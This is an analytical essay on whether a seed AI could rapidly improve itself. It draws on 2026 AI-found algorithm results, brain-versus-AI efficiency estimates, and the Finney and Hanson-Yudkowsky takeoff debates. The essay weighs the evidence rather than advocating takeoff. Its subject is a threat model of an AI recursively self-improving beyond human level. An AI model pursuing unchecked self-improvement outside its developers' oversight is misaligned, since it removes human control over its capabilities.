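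Wang then simulated random sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, a little over a million. Most programs could generate between 10 and 100 others, while the starting program picked from the whole set at random. Finding the best program by random picks alone would take about a million steps on average. In the simulations, the expected number of steps grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, and all 100 test runs on a set of 2²⁰ reached the best one. Growth was this slow because each step improved the current program's rank by a roughly constant factor. If each step halved the rank, for example, 20 steps would take it from a million to one.

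The speed depends on the score, which gives the exact distance from every program to the goal. As Wang acknowledges, calculating these distances takes longer than trying every program in turn. The model shows that search is fast for a system with a perfect measure of its ability to improve. It does not show how a real system could get such a measure, or how well the search would work with a noisy one. Wang suggests scoring programs on design tasks, which is close to what Perry did with his IQ test. The random links between programs also make the search easier by joining distant parts of the set, but real programs may not be so well connected.

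### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to set n variables to true or false so that they satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition has up to three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some number ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every case in 2^(εn) steps. If this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is true, better algorithms can reduce the multiple of n in the exponent only down to a limit. Hundreds of papers have used it to argue that other problems are hard too.

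On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, researchers posted simpler proofs within days. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count all the solutions in

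2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. Because √log n eventually grows faster than log log n, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n.

It shrinks very slowly, though. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be 0.97n. The actual constants are much worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For general 3-SAT, the number of variables required has more than 600 billion digits. In the most favourable case Majdoddin considered, with as many conditions as variables, the algorithm needed 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to overtake the earlier ones. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Both companies' papers make clear that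 nobody is meant to run the algorithms.

Within four days of the announcement, Majdoddin, working with Claude models, had reduced 2³³⁸⁵⁸ to about 2⁴²⁰ through a series of small improvements. But he proved that for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's method and all his variants of it can beat the older algorithms below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Further tuning can't make this family of algorithms useful, so a practical version would need a different kind of construction.

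The refutation also shows that a guarantee about growth rates may have little practical value. Levin's search matches the growth rate of every other algorithm, up to a constant, so in 1973 it could already solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time on lists that have a solution. This was 26 years before anyone hypothesized that it was impossible. Nobody could tell that the search was this fast because nobody knew of a fast program for it to find.

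P versus NP remains open because the new running time is still far above polynomial. Most of the practical difficulty of 3-SAT also remains. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which says in effect that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. Most of the old results about other problems still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. The new algorithms give faster methods for some of those problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. But the new algorithms don't obviously help when all the chosen points have to be connected to one another, because translating that requirement into 3-SAT takes about n log n variables, which cancels the gain.

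Expert opinion had been a poor guide to which algorithms exist. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said he was surprised, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately. A seed AI might find algorithms that most specialists consider impossible, but those algorithms may not be useful.

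### Matrix multiplication, from a stall to a floor

The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can use his method again on each smaller multiplication. This reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The exponent can't be lower than 2 because the result contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2.

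By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.376. Over the next 34 years, other researchers lowered it only to about 2.371. Most of them analysed larger and larger powers of the algebraic identity that Coppersmith and Winograd had used. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that this exact approach could never reach 2.3725, and that a wide class of variations on it could never reach 2.3078. Later refinements got just below 2.3725.

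This was a local optimum in research. Each small change to the method gave a smaller gain than the last, and such changes could never reach the better algorithms. Finney had worried in 1999 that a capable mind might be stuck at a local optimum without anyone being able to tell. In this case mathematicians could tell, because they had proved a limit on their method, but it still took another 12 years for anyone to get well past it.

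In October 2026, OpenAI's AI did so by starting from different identities, which describe how to multiply polynomials. It first proved that the exponent is below 2.258, then that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a construction that works like Strassen's. If a scheme multiplies two v × v grids with r multiplications, using it repeatedly gives an exponent of log_v r. A scheme that multiplied 16 × 16 grids with 512 multiplications, instead of the usual 4,096, would give exactly 9/4. The paper's schemes give exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4.

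Other researchers soon proved the result in different ways. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the original argument with an older tool from Coppersmith and Winograd's work, which proved useful once someone had found a better starting point. It also shows that the bound holds in every number system with the usual four operations. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives another proof.

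On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't be lower than 9/4. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that any exact method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. The proof connects matrix multiplication with checking lists for repeated items. If the exponent were below 9/4, many separate circuits for checking lists could be combined into one too small to do the job. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any limit above 2 than by the number 9/4. He also reports a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which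 contradicts OpenAI's computer-checked limit.

The limit at 9/4 applies to every exact arithmetic method, whereas the barrier at 2.3725 applied to one way of searching, and a new starting point got past it. A self-improver that reaches 9/4 can therefore stop looking for a better exponent. Its search has converged in the strict sense, but only for the exponent. Another algorithm with the same exponent could still be many times faster, and a program might not need exact products at all.

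Such limits are rare because they require a proof about every possible algorithm, including ones that nobody has thought of. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that OpenAI's proof also implies a limit on general logic circuits, which the company had apparently overlooked. To check a list of n items for repeats, such a circuit needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some a above zero. Earlier limits for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. For nearly all the programs a seed AI might try to improve, then, no known limit shows how much more efficient they could become.

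The fall from 2.371 to 2.25 is a great advance in theory and a modest one in arithmetic. For grids with a million rows and columns, the number of operations falls by a factor of

(10⁶)^(2.371 − 2.25) ≈ 5,

before taking the constants into account. The constants could easily cancel this gain, and a single grid of that size holds a trillion numbers.

### Spanning trees and elliptic curves

Progress on minimum spanning trees also reached a theoretical limit. The task is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Any method has to look at every available link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that matches this limit, and Aaronson reported it on his blog. The three researchers credited the main ideas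 entirely to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and explained those ideas.

The practical gain is again small. Bernard Chazelle's algorithm from 2000 was within a factor of about 4 of linear time for any network that could exist, although that factor grows without limit in theory. A randomised algorithm from the 1990s already took linear time on average. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm they proved was the fastest possible, up to a constant factor, among methods that only compare costs, but they couldn't say how fast it was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, then so does theirs take linear time, and it has done so for 24 years. Like Levin's search, their algorithm shows that people can have an efficient algorithm without knowing that it is efficient.

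AI has made a different kind of progress on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. A geometric rule combines known solutions in fractions to produce new ones. For example, it produces infinitely many solutions to this equation from x = 3, y = 5. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) that these searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

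These searches got further with an approach that people had already found. Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum, so nobody can tell how close 32 is to it. On matrix multiplication, by contrast, the AI changed where the search started. The same generation of AI systems can evidently do both, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a self-improver would escape its next local optimum.

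The 2026 results are evidence against the view that any search on a hard problem must get stuck where people did. They don't show how often AI gets further, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail on. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because proof checkers can verify results, and a self-improver can seldom rely on one when working on its own design.

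### Why better algorithms may not make AI faster

Yampolskiy distinguishes gains that speed a program up by a constant factor from gains that move it to a better complexity class. The second kind can be decisive because the advantage grows with the size of the problem. For example, the fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits a signal into its frequencies in about n log n steps instead of n². It takes about 50,000 times fewer steps for a million samples and works well on ordinary computers.

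However, a better growth rate helps only if the problems are large enough. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, typically with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of rows. With 10,000 rows, the new exponent saves a factor of 3 over the old record, ignoring constant factors. But AI systems never used the old record-holding algorithms, because their constant factors were too large. Methods like these also tend to move more data and accumulate more rounding error. AI chips are built to run the textbook method, or something close to it, as fast as possible.

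AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by finding better ways to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, without changing the exponent. OpenAI's proof of the exact exponent has not made any AI system faster.

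## Comparing the efficiency of AI and the brain

We can seldom prove how much more efficient a program could become, but we can compare an AI system with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and learns a language from a few years of conversation. If the AI system needs far more energy or data to do the same thing, a more efficient way exists.

Efficiency can mean how much information the design contains, how much energy each operation uses, how many operations a task takes, or how much data learning requires. AI is ahead of the brain on some of these measures and far behind on others, so we can infer little about the rest from a gap in one.

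### How much information the genome holds

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

This is an upper limit on what the genome can specify about the entire body, and the brain's share must be smaller. The tenth of the genome that selection seems to preserve comes to 78 megabytes. The futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce the whole genome to about 50 megabytes.

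The genome doesn't build a brain alone. In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's reasoning partly because development depends on so many interactions between cells. The egg also supplies the machinery that reads the DNA, but this machinery probably adds little information, since the genome contains the instructions for most of it. The outside world adds much more. In an example from Yudkowsky, a person raised in total darkness would be blind, because the visual cortex needs light to develop properly. The genes don't have to encode what the world looks like, since the light is always there.

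Learning over a lifetime adds the most information. An adult brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. At about 5 bits each, they store about 80,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't specify each connection, only rules for growing connections and changing them with experience.

A language model's weights correspond to the brain's synapses, and its training code corresponds to the genome. A complete training script for a small language model can take up less than 100 kilobytes, not counting software libraries and chip design. Measured by code size, AI is already very compact, and a seed AI would not have to write an enormous program to match the brain's design.

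### How evolution found the design

In 2006 Yudkowsky estimated that evolution can store about one bit of information in the genome per generation. If each couple has four children and two survive to reproduce, selection halves the number of candidates, which provides one bit. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees perhaps 6.5 million years ago, or 260,000 generations of 25 years. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only 33 kilobytes of information since then.

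The anatomy of the human brain seems to fit a small change from the chimpanzee's. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that the human brain is about four times as large but looks much like a scaled-up version of the chimpanzee's. He adds that evolution builds complicated mechanisms slowly, because if one mutation helps only in combination with another, the other has to become common first.

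But the physicist David MacKay showed in 2003 that, under ideal conditions, sexual reproduction can raise the rate from one bit per generation to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits. For 600 million useful bits, that would be about 24,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could have rewritten the entire genome over 260,000 generations, so the limit would not rule anything out.

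A short design can also take a very long time to find. Baum saw our genes and brains as the compressed result of evolution's vast search. In *Eric Baum* (2009), the physicist Steve Hsu complains that most estimates cover the computing power needed to simulate a brain, but not the power needed to evolve one. He also points out that a useful program must be fast as well as short. The basic laws of physics fit on one sheet of paper, but nobody could design a jet airplane by calculating directly from them.

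Hsu thought the best hope for AI was to "cheat" by using what nature has already found, as language models do to some extent when they learn from human text.

### Energy per operation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

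1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. To tell how close the brain is to this limit, we need to know how much computing it does.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main method counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, so it handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Simple models of when neurons fire give a similar range.

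Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The main uncertainty is how much of the brain's detail matters. A simulation that had to update every synapse each millisecond would need at least 10¹⁷ operations a second. One artificial network was built to imitate a single neuron in detail, and running a copy for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹.

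The next table shows what these figures imply about energy. For comparison, it uses Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, which performs up to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on about 1,000 watts.

| Brain's operations per second | Brain's energy per operation | Erasures this could pay for | B200's energy per operation, relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² joules | 700 million | 0.2 times |
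| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 7 million | 22 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 70,000 | 2,200 times |

The common belief that brains use far less energy than chips holds for the middle and high estimates but not for the low one. The brain's distance from Landauer's limit is just as uncertain. A conventional circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates and erases roughly that many bits. If each of the brain's operations is about as complex, the brain uses around 10,000 times the minimum energy at 10¹⁵ operations a second, but only about 100 times at 10¹⁷.

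### The dispute over the brain's physical limits

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Brain Efficiency* that it is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit. He reasoned that if computers could become a million times more efficient after matching the brain, an intelligence explosion might compress two decades of hardware progress into a much shorter time, but that little such progress remains if the brain is already near the limit.

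Heat can flip a bit at random, so Cannell allowed 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per bit for reliability, instead of Landauer's minimum of about 0.02. He treated a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long, each using this energy to pass on a bit. By his calculation, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. He treated synapses as analogue multipliers with 8-bit precision, which need a similar amount. Since he assumed the brain runs on 10 watts, these estimates left room to cut its power use about tenfold.

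*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A computer can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably, then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell's analogue multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, but a digital one could physically use less than 0.32. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

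In the discussion that followed, Cannell said he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit they erase, and agreed that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation". He considered the alternatives, such as superconducting wires and reversible circuits, too far from practical use to matter for the first human-level AI.

Cannell's estimate for wires has a problem even for conventional electronics. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest to check his claims. One contribution calculated the heat lost in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second and loses 0.906 watts, or roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lower bound was 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, explained what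 was wrong with picturing a wire as a chain. When the voltage at one end of a short wire changes slowly enough, it changes along the whole wire together, so no piece has to copy a bit from its neighbour.

The cable shows that Cannell's figure is an engineering estimate for very small wires, not a law of physics. The cable is a couple of centimetres thick, though, so it doesn't show how to wire a better brain. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, ended up much more sceptical of it.

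Cannell's argument about speed is less vulnerable. Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that evolution designed both the brain's hardware and its built-in software. Because the hardware is poor, with neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, he expected the software to have as much room for improvement. Cannell replies, in effect, that slow neurons are a sensible compromise, because a brain of the same design running a thousand times as fast would use about 10 kilowatts and overheat. If he is right, the slowness of neurons is weak evidence that the brain's software is poorly designed.

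None of this limits what a seed AI could gain by rewriting its code, because a better algorithm does the same task with fewer operations, even if each operation is no more efficient than before. Cannell also believes the brain's software is efficient, but he calls that argument softer and less quantitative. It rests mainly on the success of deep learning, which he had predicted.

### Operations per task

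On some tasks, programs already need far fewer operations than the brain. Yudkowsky's examples are arithmetic, where a pocket calculator beats anyone, and chess. The program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second. That is about 1/360,000 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and less than 1/3,000 of his low one. Kasparov could not use his whole brain for chess, which is a large part of why the brain is inefficient at it.

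Yudkowsky extends this argument to humanity as a whole. Counting every synapse of 7 billion people gives about 10²⁶ operations a second, but most people aren't scientists. Scientists sleep, spend decades in education, repeat one another's work and communicate slowly by speech. He suspects that the computation used to solve a scientific problem is small enough for a well-funded project to buy. Nobody has measured that computation, and the comparison with chess may not carry over to research, where no one knows what the efficient algorithm would look like.

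Language is a broader test than chess. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the largest models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, or weights. Many such models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the fraction is a tenth, and each weight takes two operations, a token takes 10¹² operations and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10¹⁵. Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person who types 40 words a minute needs about 19 minutes to write an answer of that length, and in that time the brain does about 1,100 times as much computation as the model.

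If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, its advantage shrinks to about a factor of ten. With Carlsmith's low estimate for the brain, the model would instead use about ten times as much computation as the person. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, while a brain uses about 6 watt-hours in 19 minutes. The median answer may well be shorter than 1,000 tokens, and long tasks for AI agents use far more energy, but a current model clearly doesn't use hundreds of times as much energy as a brain.

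Training a leading AI model takes several hundred times as many operations as a human brain performs in its first 18 years, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, the brain's total is about 6 × 10²³. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Patel's figures of 500 billion active weights and 100 trillion training tokens suggest a similar amount for later models, 3 × 10²⁶, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed puts the ratio anywhere from less than ten to nearly 100,000.

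A company can train a model once and then run many copies, while every person has to grow up separately. If one training run uses as much computation as 900 childhoods, the training computation per worker is lower than a human's once the copies do the work of more than 900 people.

### Data needed to learn

The largest gap is in data. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or 100,000 to a million times as many.

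The common reply that evolution was the brain's pretraining (the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text) can't be literally true, because the genome is too small to hold the contents of an education. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, though it fits in about 0.75 gigabytes if packed efficiently. Even the larger figure is tiny next to a large model's weights, which take up terabytes. Evolution could still have passed on a good learning method, useful starting connections and a sense of what to pay attention to, and these might greatly reduce the amount of data the brain needs.

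Evolution's trial and error counts as part of the effort of finding the brain's design, just as decades of human research count as part of the effort of inventing language models. But we should not count evolution as text that each child has already read.

Earlier experience also explains part of the gap. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people could finish a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers changed the pictures so that players could no longer recognise objects, players took more than 20 minutes. People learn new games quickly partly because they already know what ladders and monsters are. A fair comparison would therefore match an adult learning a new skill with a trained model learning one, not with a network that starts from random weights.

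Patel argues that trained models still learn inefficiently. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while a person who already knows how to program doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. But a model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing it once in its instructions. Current systems seem much better at using new information during a task than at turning a little of it into a lasting skill.

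Children also take in data by seeing, touching and hearing things, which Patel estimates at tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He doubts that this sensory data explains much, because people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent.

Another possible explanation is size, since larger models learn more from each token and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as the largest models have weights. Patel tested this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their language models in 2022:

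L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

Here L is the model's prediction error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, while A, B and E are constants. When a developer divides computation between size and data in the best way, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last could grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the total worse. The model would then need

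1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. That hardly touches a gap of 100,000. The formula describes networks trained in the standard way, though, so it can't tell us what a different learning method would achieve.

### Learning from as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, tests other methods directly. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. A child hears about 100 million words by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new architectures and training objectives worked best, and that the most popular idea, presenting the text in a planned order, was less effective.

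The models learned a fair amount of grammar but remained far below a 13-year-old's abilities. They could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, so the organisers had to train them further for some of the tests. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

Researchers quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* credit children's success to taking an active part in a rich social and physical world. The 2025 BabyLM competition tested simple versions of this idea. One track let models learn from a larger model's feedback, and another added pictures. Models trained on text alone generally scored higher than those given feedback, and models with pictures remained difficult to train. These results are only weak evidence against the researchers'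 explanation, because feedback from a language model is a poor substitute for a parent. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a multilingual track to the competition.

The BabyLM competition trains language models on about as many words as a child encounters, but it does not match the amount of computation a child's brain performs. One standard model in the 2025 competition had 120 million weights and was trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which took roughly 10¹⁸ operations. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 400,000 times as many by the age of 13. The organisers limited repeated passes over the training data, partly because these had helped in 2024 and favoured teams with more computers. Models trained with more computation did not always do better in 2025, though.

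In Atari games, extra computation has replaced much of the data a system needs. DeepMind's DQN learned each game from about 38 days of play. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 beat the average human score across a set of these games after two hours of play on each, about 1/450 as much. It practises inside its own model of the game and re-analyses old experience, which takes more computation for every second of play. It still did badly at games that seldom give a reward. If language learning allows a similar trade, a system could learn from as little data as the brain does and still need more computation than today's models.

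### Yudkowsky's argument from power and efficiency

Yudkowsky used the brain's efficiency to argue that a seed AI would pass the human level quickly. The philosopher Max More had doubted that human-level AI would soon become drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky replied in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that intelligence depends on power (raw computing speed) and efficiency (how much intelligence the design gets from that power), and that a more intelligent AI is better at improving its own efficiency.

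Suppose the first seed AI is so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the brain's computing power. Once it has redesigned itself to be as efficient as the brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to match its original intelligence. It can use the other 99% to become more intelligent, which helps it find further efficiency gains. A less efficient first design would gain even more intelligence from reaching the brain's efficiency.

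Yudkowsky also described the opposite case, in which human programmers are more efficient designers than evolution. The first human-level AI might then run on a tenth of the brain's computing power. It would have no spare hardware, and might find no design better than its creators' own. It could stay at about the human level for years, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. He also allowed that human intelligence might be a universal bottleneck, since no one we know of has got past it.

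The argument assumes that the AI starts out much less efficient than the brain, but a current model appears to be more efficient when it runs. At 10¹² operations per token and 50 tokens a second, it uses 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, a twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Training, however, takes hundreds of times as much computation as a brain does during childhood, so the hundredfold saving could come from there. A system that learned as efficiently as a brain could in principle repeat Grok 4's training with about 0.1% of the computation.

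It also assumes that the AI can find such a design and that the design will suit its hardware. Byrnes has guessed that human-level AI could run, and even train, on a single gaming graphics card. Such a card can perform around 10¹⁴ operations a second, within Carlsmith's range, but its memory is far too small to store as many connections as the brain has. Storing 10¹⁴ connections at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 500 B200 chips. The brain keeps its memory in the same synapses that do the computing, while a chip has to fetch each weight from separate memory. A program could therefore match the brain's number of operations and still need most of its hardware for memory.

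Finally, the freed hardware has to make the AI more intelligent. The simplest use is to run more copies of the AI. A hundred human-level copies working as researchers might speed up the next discovery, though none would be more intelligent than before. The AI could instead train a larger successor. According to DeepMind's formula, a hundred times as much training computation roughly halves the part of the prediction error that training can remove. Nobody knows how much that would increase the AI's intelligence or its skill at finding the next improvement.

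The 1998 argument therefore shows how a sudden jump could happen if the AI can find a much more efficient way of learning. The brain proves that such efficiency is possible in at least one kind of hardware. It doesn't prove that a program could find the method quickly, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it and left no record of which steps were hard. The brain also doesn't set an upper limit on efficiency. Chess programs became far more efficient than the brain once people found the right algorithms, but nobody knows whether the brain is close to the best possible design for learning in general or as far from it as Kasparov was from Deep Rybka in chess.

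## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even if a far more efficient design exists, a seed AI will reach it soon only if its ability to improve itself keeps up with the growing difficulty of the remaining improvements. Hal Finney proposed a way to compare the two in his 1999 post about why Perry's program had stalled. He suspected that each improvement had also made the program more complicated, and therefore harder to improve again.

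### Finney's gain

Finney defined the "intelligence gain" of a change to a program as the increase in the program's intelligence divided by the increase in its complexity. He took the term "gain" from physics, where an amplifier with a gain above 1 puts out a larger signal than it takes in.

If a change makes the program 10% smarter and 20% more complicated, the gain is 0.5. Ten such changes make the program 2.6 times as smart and 6.2 times as complicated. If its skill at improving itself depends on its ratio of intelligence to complexity, that skill has fallen by more than half. In Finney's other case, each change makes the program 50% smarter and only 25% more complicated, so the gain is 2. After ten changes the program is 58 times as smart and 9 times as complicated, and the ratio has risen sixfold. Finney saw no reason for the gain to stay constant. A program that reached a stretch where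 the gain was well below 1 would stop there or get through it very slowly.

Finney's formula is hard to apply because neither intelligence nor complexity has a clear unit. Suppose a change raises a program's success rate from 80% to 90% and makes its code 25% longer. Measured by success rate, the program is 12.5% better, so the gain is 12.5/25, or 0.5. But the program also makes half as many errors, and if we count that as twice as good, the gain is 100/25, or 4. Code length is a poor measure of complexity, too. And the formula gives a negative gain to a change that makes a program both smarter and simpler, even though that is the most useful kind of change.

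The complexity of the whole program may also matter less than Finney thought if, as Yudkowsky suggested, the program modifies itself one subsection at a time. A program with 200 modules is twice as large as one with 100, but each module can be as easy to rewrite as before, depending on how the modules interact. If any module can depend on any other, going from 100 modules to 200 raises the number of pairs to check from 4,950 to 19,900, about a fourfold increase.

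### Sudden jumps or many small gains

Yudkowsky had described a similar threshold in 1998, when he used the concepts of power and efficiency to argue that a seed AI would soon pass the human level. At what he called the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence yields enough extra efficiency to produce another gain at least as large, or to keep the improvements going. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck before this point, probably while it still couldn't understand its own architecture. Once it understood its architecture, he expected it to go well past the human level before it stopped again.

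He expected jumps because a series of gains either sustains itself or dies out. If each gain is 0.9 times the size of the last, all the gains together add up to ten times the first. If each is 1.1 times the last, the first 50 add up to more than 1,100 times the first. A small change in this ratio around 1 can therefore determine whether improvement stalls or takes off. The takeoff could still be slow, because the ratio doesn't measure how long each round takes.

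The economist Robin Hanson replied the next day by pointing to the history of human progress. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but Hanson thought this advantage is offset because people make the easy, valuable improvements first. Big, easy improvements are rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. A whole economy also improves together. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy improvements when nothing else had.

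Hanson made a related argument in 1996, when computing power was doubling every 18 months. If this depended heavily on the researchers' intelligence, he argued, companies would pay much more for intelligent researchers. He wrote that good ideas were plentiful and the main expense was trying them out. He expected AI to bring faster growth, but not growth that kept accelerating. His test gives a different result today. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, so companies now seem to think the best researchers make a large difference. But trying ideas out is still expensive because it takes so much computing power.

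In reply, Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's account of human evolution, but only for the past 50,000 years. Before that, he saw long periods of stability and sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He thought AI research had followed the same pattern, with a few big wins, including neural networks and EURISKO, and many failures. He also argued that human history was a poor guide, because evolution had optimised people, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself.

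The example of the Cro-Magnons is weaker now because archaeologists have since found beads and engraved pigment in Africa from tens of thousands of years earlier, which make the change look much more gradual. When Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions rested on, if not on comparisons with other kinds of growth, Yudkowsky answered in effect that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work. Nobody had built that design, so there was no evidence that his prediction was right.

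### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools can be used to improve one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

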